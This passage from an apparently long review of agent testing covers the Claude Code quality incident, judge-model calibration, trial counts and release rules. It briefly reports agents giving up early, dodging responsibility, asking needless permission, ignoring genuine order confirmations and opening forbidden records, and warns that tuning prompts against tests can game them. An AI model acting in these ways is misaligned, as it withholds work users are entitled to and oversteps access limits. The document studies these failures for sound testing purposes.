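Ma and colleagues support their argument with examples like these. They did not count how many failures each kind of check would catch by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how many more failures testers would miss if they dropped one kind.

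Ma and colleagues' repairs show why a team of agents still needs a full run after a developer fixes one hand-over. They repaired all five workflows and ran each 20 more times with one model. The repaired staff-data workflow, for example, passes the employee's permissions along with her request. The original failure appeared in only three of the 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. They didn't rerun the unrepaired workflows for comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A model that audited the new traces also reported 30 other problems. The researchers classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as leads that they couldn't confirm.

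## Deployed systems: incident reports and surveys of developers

In the simulated contract review and discount request, researchers chose the deadlines and the people involved. Developers of deployed agents can't control what their customers do, and some have published accounts of faults that their tests missed. Surveys of developers and their code show which tests they write.

### Three changes to Claude Code

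On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from many developers that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made mistakes in complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published nine days later, traced the decline to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | Released | Undone | Purpose | How it got through |
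|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Shorter waits | Tests showed slightly worse results, and the company accepted them |
| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Faster and cheaper return to an old session | The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Shorter output | The tests that the company ran showed no regression |

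Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the agent less intelligent. The tests had measured the drop in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless counts this among the problems that the tests failed to catch.

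The tests missed the other two changes. The pattern of complaints was confusing because the three changes affected different models and sessions at different times. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was active between April 10 and April 16. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the agent initially reproduced the problems.

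### A memory fault that needed a stale session

A model can't see its earlier reasoning unless the harness sends it again with each request. Claude Code normally does this, so that the model knows why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. To make repeated requests cheaper, Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of the conversation, which they delete after a period of inactivity. A user who returns later has to wait and pay for the servers to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to shorten that first request by leaving out old reasoning. The fault unfolded as follows:

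1. A user leaves a session for more than an hour, and the temporary copy expires.
2. She sends a message. The harness tells the API (the interface through which programs use the model) to keep only the latest block of reasoning. This is what the developers intended.
3. She sends a second message. The harness should now go back to sending the reasoning in full, but it repeats the instruction to discard all but the latest block. It does the same on every later turn.
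4. If she writes while the model is in the middle of using a tool, her message starts a new turn, and the model loses even its reasoning about the current task.
5. The agent continues to edit files and call tools with less and less record of why. It forgets things, repeats itself and makes odd choices of tool.

The repeated removal also stopped the servers from reusing their temporary copies. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

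The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and affected only internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

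According to the company, the fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. A test of whether the harness requests removal of the reasoning after an idle hour would pass, and so would a test of whether the API removes what the harness requests. An end-to-end test that opens a new session and finishes within the hour would also pass, because it never triggers the removal. Even a test with a stale session would miss the fault if it stopped after the first message, since removing the reasoning at that point was correct.

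A suitable test would move the clock forward by an hour, send several messages and check which reasoning the later requests contain. It could use prepared replies instead of a model. Such a test takes little effort to run, but someone has to think of the stale session first. This illustrates Weyuker's point that adequate tests of a program may never send one of its components the input that exposes that component's fault. Even a team with both component and end-to-end tests will miss a fault if neither kind covers the state in which it occurs.

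Code review doesn't require reproducing that state. When Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change and the related code, the reviewer found the fault when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This was one fault, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer model raises.

### A prompt change and a broader test suite

The instruction to write less limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It did not depend on rare conditions to take effect. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regression and released it with Opus 4.7.

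During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The line had hurt the quality of the agent's code in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in a different prompt might have given a different result.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the test contained or whether 3% means percentage points. If 3% does mean percentage points, and the agent normally passes 85% of the tasks, two independent runs would need more than 2,000 tasks each to detect the drop four times out of five. The original suite may therefore have been too small to show the drop, or may have lacked the kind of task on which the agent got worse. The company changed both the method and the suite, so its account doesn't show which change mattered more. Chance is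 a less likely explanation because two models showed the same drop.

Detecting the two faults requires different tests. Running more programming tasks in fresh sessions would have helped the company find the problem with the prompt, but no number of them would have revealed the memory fault. A single deterministic test of a stale session could have revealed the memory fault, though not the problem with the prompt.

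### An outside audit of the traces

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, audited her team's Claude Code records. The audit covered 6,852 session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to TechRadar, the audit also found that cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day.

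The audit measured steps in real work, including any stale sessions the team happened to create. But all its data came from one team with unusual habits. VibeCodeHQ, a programming blog, reports that engineers ran more than 50 sessions at once and that Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the records. The faults under investigation affected that same model in Claude Code.

InfoQ says the audit's symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim. However, the records end in early April, before the instruction to write less, so they can't be evidence about that change. Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before the first of the three changes. Either some of the decline had another cause, such as a change in the team's work, or her starting date is too early.

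### The agent that stopped placing orders

The restaurant agent in the layer-by-layer injection study also had a real failure. Its rules forbid it to place an order until the customer explicitly confirms. After the agent occasionally broke this rule, the developers tightened it, and the agent began to ignore genuine confirmations. Zhang and colleagues report that in about half of the conversations in the affected period, a customer's "confirm" led to no order. The overall score from the model that judged live runs barely changed. People found the fault by reading the transcripts.

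The component suite had no test for this failure. A test that the agent calls `create_order` after a confirmation would have belonged under tool selection, one of the slices the suite didn't cover. So the developers knew about the gap, but the suite couldn't detect the failure. An end-to-end test could also have caught it by checking the records for the order after the customer confirmed.

Adding a test afterwards protects only against later changes. Zhang and colleagues describe their suite as a drift detector, because it compares the agent's behaviour with a recording of its earlier behaviour. If they had made that recording while the agent was ignoring confirmations, the tests would have passed with the fault present and failed once it was fixed.

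### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) looked more closely at the same agent's automated checks. In one batch of 100 generated conversations, most with five to nine customer messages, the release check did not fail any conversation, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge model's scores and notes had no effect on the release check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a condition written in code. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, of which 114 concerned the confirmation rule or the contents of the cart.

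The judge's scoring form made the problem worse. It had only three headings: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The form had no heading for state, safety, recovery or rules such as confirmation, which accounted for half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers had found across all batches.

Many of these problems also involve several messages. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in her cart, said she had just realised she was allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm anyway. A grader has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart to determine whether the agent acted safely, and a judge that scores only the last reply for tone can't do this.

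Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing headings and using the judge's notes to block releases. They haven't tested this, and it could produce many false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. In a separate sample of 80, two people reviewed conversations without seeing the judge's scores; one found defects in 19% and the other in 11%. The samples may differ, but the gap is large enough that a team should check the notes against human labels before relying on them.

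If a team knows how accurate its judge is, it can correct the share of conversations that the judge reports as defective:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of defective conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it does not flag. Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations and its sensitivity is 20%. With perfect specificity, the true failure rate is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. With a specificity of 95%, it is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so the formula gives 0/0, and the check's reported failure rate of zero contains no information about the agent.

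The study's 20% sensitivity figure is rough because it comes from counts of recurring problems rather than labelled conversations. In one batch, for example, the automated checks caught two of nine problems. The generated conversations also contained more difficult situations than ordinary customers would create, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects.

### Why incidents can't give a success rate

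Anthropic published its account after weeks of public complaints. A consultant told LeadDev that the account appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change. If a component test stops a faulty change before release, nobody outside the company normally hears about it. Public incidents are mostly cases in which tests missed the fault, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of faults component or whole-system tests catch.

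The companies also investigated themselves. Anthropic names the kinds of test that missed the memory fault but doesn't describe the test cases, so an outsider can't tell how close the tests came to finding it. Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's agent and recommend the kind of component test suite they built.

Neither account includes a comparison. Measuring how much a stale-session test helps would require similar teams with and without such tests, or a record of every fault that a team's tests caught and missed over a fixed period. Without that, a developer can't tell from the Claude Code incident whether to spend the next hour on component tests or end-to-end tests. The incident does show that a change can pass both and still be unsafe.

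### Which components developers test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 Python frameworks for building agents and 439 applications that use them. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions, and the researchers classified a random sample of 377 by hand.

Across frameworks and applications, more than 70% of the tests covered tools and workflows. Tools and similar resources alone accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 40% in applications. Less than 5% of all tests covered the part in which a model plans, and about 1% involved prompts. Developers mostly test the parts that give the same result every time. Few projects would have had an automated test for a change like the instruction telling Claude Code to write less.

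These percentages are based on the number of tests and don't measure how well the tests work. A payment tool that has to reject 20 kinds of invalid request needs more tests than a short prompt, so an equal split wouldn't necessarily be better. The sample also leaves out many projects with little testing. Hasan and colleagues excluded 705 of the 1,144 applications that met their other criteria because those 705 had fewer than two test files with the standard Python name.

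Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands and OpenClaw, and measured how much of the code the tests reach. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* concentrates on harness code that depends on the model's output. For the refund agent, this would include the code that reads a tool call and determines whether it runs.

On average, existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this part of the harness. Xiong and colleagues then planted small faults in the code, a method called mutation testing, and the tests detected an average of 33.6% of them. The detection rate ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 70.9% for Kimi Code, a programming agent. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing, either because the fault had no effect on the result or because the test didn't check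 for it.

The researchers also examined 700 points where the harness chooses between two or more paths. Existing tests tried every path at 26% of these points and none at 50%. The coverage depended on what the code was for:

| Purpose or input of the code | Points where tests tried every path |
|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 38% |
| Using the accumulated context | 22% |
| Handling feedback from the environment | 18% |
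| Recovering from errors | 18% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 14% |

Tools are the most tested part in this study too, although it measures coverage and Hasan and colleagues counted tests. A tool call has a fixed format, so a developer can easily write valid and invalid examples. Recovery and coordination depend on what happened earlier in a run, so a test has to recreate that history. The memory fault in Claude Code also depended on earlier events.

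Kimi Code's developers made such histories easier to build by giving their tests a shared set of fake models, scripted sequences of replies and local stand-ins for outside services. OpenClaw also has many stand-ins, but its developers organised them case by case, and its tests detected 53% of the planted faults. The shared tools plausibly contributed to the difference, but a comparison of two projects doesn't prove that they did.

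The untested code contains faults. Xiong and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to write tests for this part of the harness. It found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and the agents' developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Its tests also detected 43 of 250 past faults in the projects, compared with two for the best general-purpose test generator, but missed the other 83%.

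*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) surveyed 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests for failures in multi-step tool use remain rare. The survey covers only what is visible in public repositories, so it can't show whether a safeguard works after release.

### How far teams rely on people

Companies keep many of their tests private, so researchers have to ask about them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results concern 86 surveyed systems that were in use or being piloted.

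Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% used human judgement, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules written in code. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 74% figure is about 57% to 86%. According to the paper's summary, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure includes everyone who used human judgement, even if they relied more on another method.

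Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five had built their own task sets. Some teams lacked public data or had to adapt the agent to each client. Others learned about errors late. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance, for example, might become clear only when a patient's approval was delayed or the company lost money.

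Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams sent experts the cases in which the judge had low confidence and checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch errors that the judge made with high confidence.

"Human evaluation" in this survey covers two activities. Experts help write and grade tests before release, and they approve an agent's proposed actions during normal use. An engineer who rejects a bad repair prevents harm in that case but doesn't necessarily add a test that would catch the same fault in the next version. This close supervision is common. Of the 60 systems for which the survey has an answer, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

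The survey probably overrepresents teams close to the researchers, who recruited through their professional networks and events. It dates from 2025, and practices may have changed since. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Human reviewers miss defects too. Two people independently read the 80 conversations with the ordering agent and agreed in 72 cases on whether the conversation had a defect. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had found a real defect that the other had missed.

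## Engineering practice: a test plan for both levels

Automated checks and human readers each missed defects in the ordering agent, so a team needs several kinds of test that miss different defects. The table gives a plan for the refund agent. Fast checks of ordinary code run on every commit (a saved change to the code), and slow trials of the whole agent run before a release.

| What the team tests | Input | Grader | When it runs | Cost | What it misses |
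|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and harness code | Fixed arguments, a fake clock, scripted model replies | Code | Every commit | Seconds, no model fees | Whether a real model would make the right call |
| The model's next step | Saved contexts, each tried many times | Code for tool calls, a judge model for messages | Every night, and after a change to the model, instructions or tool descriptions | One model call per trial | Faults in the code that builds the context, and loops over many steps |
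| Hand-overs | One component's real output, passed to the next | Code, plus a judge model for free text | Every night, and after a change on either side | One or two model calls per trial | Failures that need more parts or a longer history |
| The whole agent | Complete tasks with a simulated customer and a fresh database | Code for payment records and shop rules, a judge model for messages | Before each release | Minutes and many model calls per trial | Situations that no task contains, and often the cause of a failure |
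| Real conversations | All traces for the code, a sample for people | Code, then people | Code continuously, people every week | Staff time | Faults that have not yet reached a customer |
| Past failures | The situation in which the agent failed | Whichever grader detects the failure | With the other tests at the same level | Low for each test, but the collection grows | New kinds of failure |

### Contracts and traces

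A developer can't test a component until she has decided what it should do. Software engineers call this specification a contract. It covers the inputs the component accepts, the output it must return and the records it may change.

| Component | Contract | Test that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| `check_policy` | Allows a full refund for damage within 30 days of delivery if the shop has a photograph, and changes no records | Days 30 and 31, with and without a photograph |
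| `issue_refund` | Pays no more than the price of the order, and pays only once if the same request arrives twice | Send one request twice and expect one payment |
| Memory search | Returns notes about this customer only, and marks any value that a later note replaced | Store $20, then $25, and expect only $25 as the current amount |
| Choice of next step | Requests a refund only after the policy allows it and the customer agrees to the amount | Two saved contexts that differ only in her consent |

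The developers discover the double refund while still writing the contract for `issue_refund`, because they have to decide what the payment tool should do when the harness repeats a request.

The next step is to record traces that a test can search. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from BMW and Amazon Web Services that uses OpenTelemetry, a framework for recording what software does. Each turn of the conversation gets its own identifier, and every model call, memory search and tool call in that turn becomes a timed entry. A conversation identifier joins the turns into a full record.

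The refund agent should also give each memory note and refund request a permanent identifier. A developer who finds a $20 payment that should have been $25 can then follow it back to the note the model read and the session that produced the note. The trace should also include the versions of the model, instructions and tools, because nobody can recreate the run without them.

### Mocks and assertions

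Kohl and colleagues combine traces with mocks and assertions, two techniques from ordinary software testing. A mock has the same interface as the component it replaces but returns preset replies. Assertions check what the agent did. The pseudocode test below scripts the start of the kettle conversation and then gives control to the real model.

```
test no_refund_before_consent:
    model = scripted_model(
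        call look_up_order(order = 4471),
        call check_policy(order = 4471, reason = "damaged"),
        then use the real model)
    payments = fake_payment_tool()

    trace = run_agent(model, payments,
        "The kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked. I want a refund.")

    assert trace contains check_policy(order = 4471)
    assert payments.total_paid == 0
```

The customer hasn't yet agreed to an amount, so the agent should ask her and pay nothing. The assertion about `check_policy` tests only the harness, because the script supplied that call. The assertion about the payment tests what the real model does next, which can vary between runs, so the team has to run this test several times. An agent that never pays anyone would also pass, so the team needs a matching test in which the customer agrees and the payment tool must record $40.

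In a similar test for BMW's driver assistant, a script takes the conversation through a vehicle diagnosis, and then a real model has to book an appointment for winter tyres. The assertions check which tool the model calls and with what arguments, not the wording of the reply, so the same approach works for requests in several languages.

Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test provides little information about the integration if every component is a mock. At least one test should use a fake clock to delay the payment tool's reply, to catch the double refund.

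The evidence for this method is qualitative. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found causes faster and reused tests across projects, but the study had no comparison group. Their tests covered 96% of the driver assistant's code, which had only 136 statements.

### The gate on every commit

Tests of ordinary code are fast enough to run on every change. The ordering agent's 225 layer tests take 2.39 seconds in total and incur no model fees, while a live conversation with the same agent takes a median of 73 seconds, and one in 20 takes more than 192. Zhang and colleagues use these tests as a gate that blocks a change if the pass rate of any slice falls below its recorded level. Because the gate checks each slice separately, an improvement in one can't offset a decline in another.

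The gate reports a slice with no tests as "none", never as 100%. Suppose the refund agent passes all 100 of its tool tests and has no memory tests. An ordinary average would be 100%, which suggests that the memory works, but the gate's report lists the memory as untested. The gate also treats the loss of coverage as a failure, so a team can't make a failing slice pass by deleting all its tests.

The rule is easy to meet, since a slice counts as covered once it has one test case. The ordering agent's slice for keeping the right language and region had only one test case, and its health slice had three. Zhang and colleagues flag such slices as needing more.

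The gate compares results with a locked baseline (a recording of earlier behaviour), so it detects changes from the baseline but not errors already in it. Suppose a programmer typed 60 days into `check_policy` instead of 30, and the team generated the expected results by running the tool. The test for day 45 would then require the wrong refund. The team can avoid this by taking expected results from the shop's written policy and asking a second person to approve any change to the baseline.

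### Saved contexts and hand-overs

The gate can't test choices that a real model makes. To test those, the team saves contexts from real and simulated runs and asks the model for its next step many times in each one. The set should include contexts in which the agent must act and others in which it must not. Anthropic learned this while testing web search in Claude. Testing only questions that need a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows.

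Hand-over tests use one component's real output as the next one's input. For the refund agent, the tester could run the session in which the customer and the shop raise a refund from $20 to $25, and let the agent write its own note. The tester would then start a second session in which the customer asks for the money. Code can check for $25 in the saved note, in the context that the harness builds, and in the refund request. If the amount is right in the note but missing from the context, the fault is in the search or the code that builds the context.

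### How many trials a team needs

The number of trials depends on the size of the drop that the team wants to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop, each version of the agent needs about this many independent runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. For a drop from 85% to 80%, n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16)/0.0025, or about 900.

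| Success rate before the change | Runs per version to detect a 5-point drop | Runs per version to detect a 20-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 900 | 70 |
| 98% | 270 | 40 |

Running 900 conversations one after another, at 73 seconds each, would take about 18 hours. The same number of component trials needs only 900 model calls, so the team can run enough of them to detect small drops in performance on a single decision, such as whether to wait for consent. For the whole agent, the team may have to test only for larger drops on most changes and save the large suite for releases.

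The table also supports Anthropic's advice to keep two test suites. Regression tests cover what the agent already does well and should pass nearly every time, so a drop in the pass rate is easy to notice. Capability tests cover tasks the agent still often fails, and they move to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably.

Running the kettle complaint a hundred times measures the agent's success on that complaint precisely but reveals little about customers with other problems, so the team also needs new tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describe models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores. A team could use these estimates to decide whether to add repeats or tasks.

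### When a noisy result should block a release

A failure in a deterministic test should always block a change, because chance can't explain it. Tests with a real model need a different rule. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change because of a single noisy run. They prefer to run tests in batches and track the pass rate over time. This is sensible for everyday changes, but a team also needs a rule for releases.

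A team can set the largest acceptable drop in success rate in advance, say 5 points, and require evidence that the real drop is smaller. Suppose the old version succeeds in 85% of 500 runs and the new one in 84% of another 500. The measured drop is 1 point, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 4.8 points, so the release can go ahead. If the new version scores 83%, the upper end is 5.8 points and the team should run more trials. If the interval still extends beyond 5 points when the budget runs out, the release should wait.

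This rule puts the burden of proof on the new version. If both versions succeed 85% of the time, each needs about 630 runs to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. Comparing the versions task by task reduces this to about 250 tasks if their results differ on one task in ten.

Serious violations need a stricter rule. If the trace shows that the new version paid a stranger, the team should investigate that run even if the average score rose. If the old version makes the same mistake equally often, delaying the release won't protect customers, and it is better to make `issue_refund` reject the payment. Even 300 runs without a violation provide limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

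Teams also should not rerun a failed test until it passes, because an agent that succeeds half the time would pass at least one of three attempts 88% of the time. They should set the number of trials before testing starts, or use a sequential test like the one in AgentAssay.

### Calibrating the graders

An unreliable grader can block a good release or pass a bad one. Anthropic advises teams to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to prepare a reference solution that passes every grader. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the company considers the task itself most likely broken. The research organisation METR found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, which penalised models for following the instructions.

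Anthropic recommends using a separate judge model for each quality, such as tone or accuracy, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The team then needs to compare each judge's verdicts with those of experts on the same conversations to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Comparing the judge with human labels takes more labels than a team might expect. If the judge catches 16 of 20 defective conversations, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If 5% of conversations are defective, people have to read about 400 to find those 20. Adding conversations with planted faults reduces the reading, although these faults may be easier to recognise than real ones. The team should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions, because either change can shift the scores even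 when the agent is the same.

### GroundEval's contracts as an alternative to a judge

For some questions, code can replace the judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes contracts for the evidence behind an answer. The software runs the agent, records its tool calls and drafts a contract, which a person then corrects. The final contract lists what the agent must check, which records it may read and how recent those records may be. Code scores later runs against the contract, so the same trace always gets the same score.

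A contract for the refund agent could require it to search the memory before telling a customer that the shop has no photograph. An agent that never searched was only guessing, even if there is no photograph.

In Flynt's example, an agent had to find out whether an employee had created a certain document. It answered that she hadn't, but the document existed and the agent had never opened it. Two judge models scored the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it 0. The judges received only the question and the agent's prose, not the trace or the correct answer. An end-to-end test with a known answer would also have caught this error. The comparison shows that a judge needs evidence, but it doesn't show that a judge would fail if it had the same evidence as GroundEval.

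GroundEval also combines the answer and the path to it into one number:

adjusted score = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × path score) × (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ add up to 1, and v is the rate at which the agent broke access or time rules. If one in ten tool calls in an otherwise perfect run opened another customer's record, the run would still score 0.9², or 81%. A team should give such rules a separate pass/fail check. In one of Flynt's examples, an agent opened forbidden records seven times, but its adjusted score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty.

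The test on 96 questions used one model in a simulated company. Giving the agent tools lowered its answer score on two of the three kinds of question, from 0.49 to 0.36 on questions about whether something was absent and from 0.22 to 0.06 on questions about cause and effect. Flynt doesn't explain why, so the scores may partly reflect the questions or the required answer format. The method also shares a weakness with the locked baseline. If the agent skips the identity check in the run used to draft the contract, the draft will omit the check too, and the reviewer has to notice that it's missing.

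### From test results to a decision to deploy

The shop can't decide whether to use the agent from a score of 85% alone. It also needs to know whether staff can find the other 15% and what that costs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes READY, a procedure for evaluating an agent together with the people who review its work. The organisation first defines success, which can include following the rules as well as reaching the right outcome. It then sets a reliability target and looks for the cheapest form of review that meets it.

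In the simplest version, the agent states its confidence in each result. The organisation accepts results above a threshold and sends the rest to a person:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of results accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the success rate among the cases people review. Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 85% of cases, the shop accepts the most confident 70% of results from each, and staff resolve 95% of the rest correctly. If 97% of the first agent's accepted results are right, the overall success rate is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.95, or about 96%. If the second agent's confidence is less informative and only 88% of its accepted results are right, the overall rate is about 90%. Only the first agent would meet a 95% target with this amount of review.

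In this design, the agent's proposed refund has to wait until after the decision to accept or review it, because reviewing a payment that has already gone out would not prevent the error.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 audits of medical records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These review rates depend on an assumption about how well reviewers perform, and a 76% target would be too low for refunds. In the refund example, the first agent meets the 95% target only if staff resolve at least 90% of the reviewed cases correctly.

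In READY, the team also chooses the threshold on one set of cases, freezes it and tests it on another. The threshold passes only if a lower confidence bound on the reliability, not just the measured rate, meets the target. If 192 of 200 new cases succeed, the measured rate is 96% but the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 93%, so a 95% target isn't met. Meeting that target takes at least 59 cases with no failures, or 93 with one.

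Repeated runs of one case don't count as new cases in this calculation, and several complaints from the same customer should be grouped. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, it needs a fresh set of cases.

### After release

Real customers will create situations that the team didn't foresee. Code can check every trace against a few important rules, such as that the amount charged must match the amount the customer agreed to. People can then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards institute NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

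Each confirmed failure should become a test. Kohl and colleagues recommend writing the test from the trace of the customer's complaint before repairing the agent. The test has to fail first, which confirms that it reproduces the problem, and then pass after the repair.

The team should look for the lowest level at which a failure appears. If the agent paid $20 instead of $25, a developer can give the memory search the same notes and check whether it returns the old amount as current. If it does, a component test is enough to reproduce the fault and can run on every commit. The double refund and Claude Code's memory fault appear only when several parts run together, so they need an integration test.

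One end-to-end test of each failure is also worth keeping, because the component test only catches the same fault in the memory. A later change to the model could make the agent pay the old amount for another reason.

### Official guidance

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends testing at both levels in the January 2026 version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA considers unit and integration tests still relevant and adds tests of task completion, policy compliance, tool calls and responses to errors. It advises organisations to test whole workflows, to test agents individually and together, and to repeat tests on varied data. It also suggests grading structured tool calls with code and free-form reasoning with models or people, and adding an overall evaluation that can detect patterns across steps.

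The framework doesn't specify how many trials to run or what result should block a release. IMDA updated it on 20 May with new practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's announcement of the original framework, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says IMDA is developing separate guidelines for testing agents.

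American guidance is less specific to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models. The draft focuses on what models can do, and researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to cover reliability as well, because agents often behave inconsistently on the same task. In April, slides from NIST (2026) still listed agent evaluation as a research topic.

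A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) excludes agent evaluations from its scope but says many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and to work by METR and by Rabanser and colleagues on agent reliability and the design of harnesses and test environments. Developers can cite Singapore's framework to support testing at both levels, but they have to set the sample sizes and thresholds themselves.

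### The cost of upkeep

Every test adds maintenance work. A new refund policy changes the expected results, a new tool makes saved contexts outdated, and a new model may take routes that no saved context covers. Developers who face many failures from outdated tests may update the baseline without reading them, which could record a real fault as expected behavior. Anthropic found that upkeep worked best when a dedicated team owned the shared testing software and product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

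Kohl and colleagues expect reuse to make tests worth the effort, and cite a study of ordinary software in which this was true of tests that teams used more than ten times. Their own study of agents has no comparable figures. A check that `issue_refund` never pays twice will probably remain useful for years, while a check on the wording of a plan may be useful only until the model is replaced. This is a good reason to test rules and results first, and to delete a component test when the component no longer exists.

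### Better component scores, worse product

A team that rewards higher component scores may make the product worse. In earlier experiments, retrieving more notes improved recall but harmed the best memory system's performance on household tasks. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a language model rewrite an agent's instructions until a failing test passes, with the other tests as a safeguard. Those tests protect only the behaviour they cover. For example, the model could satisfy the consent test by making the refund agent ask for confirmation three times, and customers might give up.

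The team can reduce this risk by using component scores to find faults and whole-agent results to decide on releases. It should also keep some end-to-end tasks out of both manual and automated tuning. If a change raises component scores while results on those tasks stay flat or fall, it may have improved the scores without improving the agent.

### Where to start

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, arguing that small samples are enough because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The calculation partly supports this. For an agent with an 85% success rate and one run per task, 50 tasks would reveal a 20-point drop about two times in three, and 20 tasks would reveal it about one time in three. Fifty tasks would reveal a 5-point drop only about one time in ten. A suite this small is useful for finding a badly broken agent but not for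 approving small changes to a mature one.

Kohl and colleagues favour the test pyramid, which has many lightweight component tests at the bottom and few resource-intensive end-to-end tests at the top. Mullen and Gunderman would wait longer before building a test suite. They think developers of a new programming agent should rely on instinct and on using it themselves until it can work on its own code.

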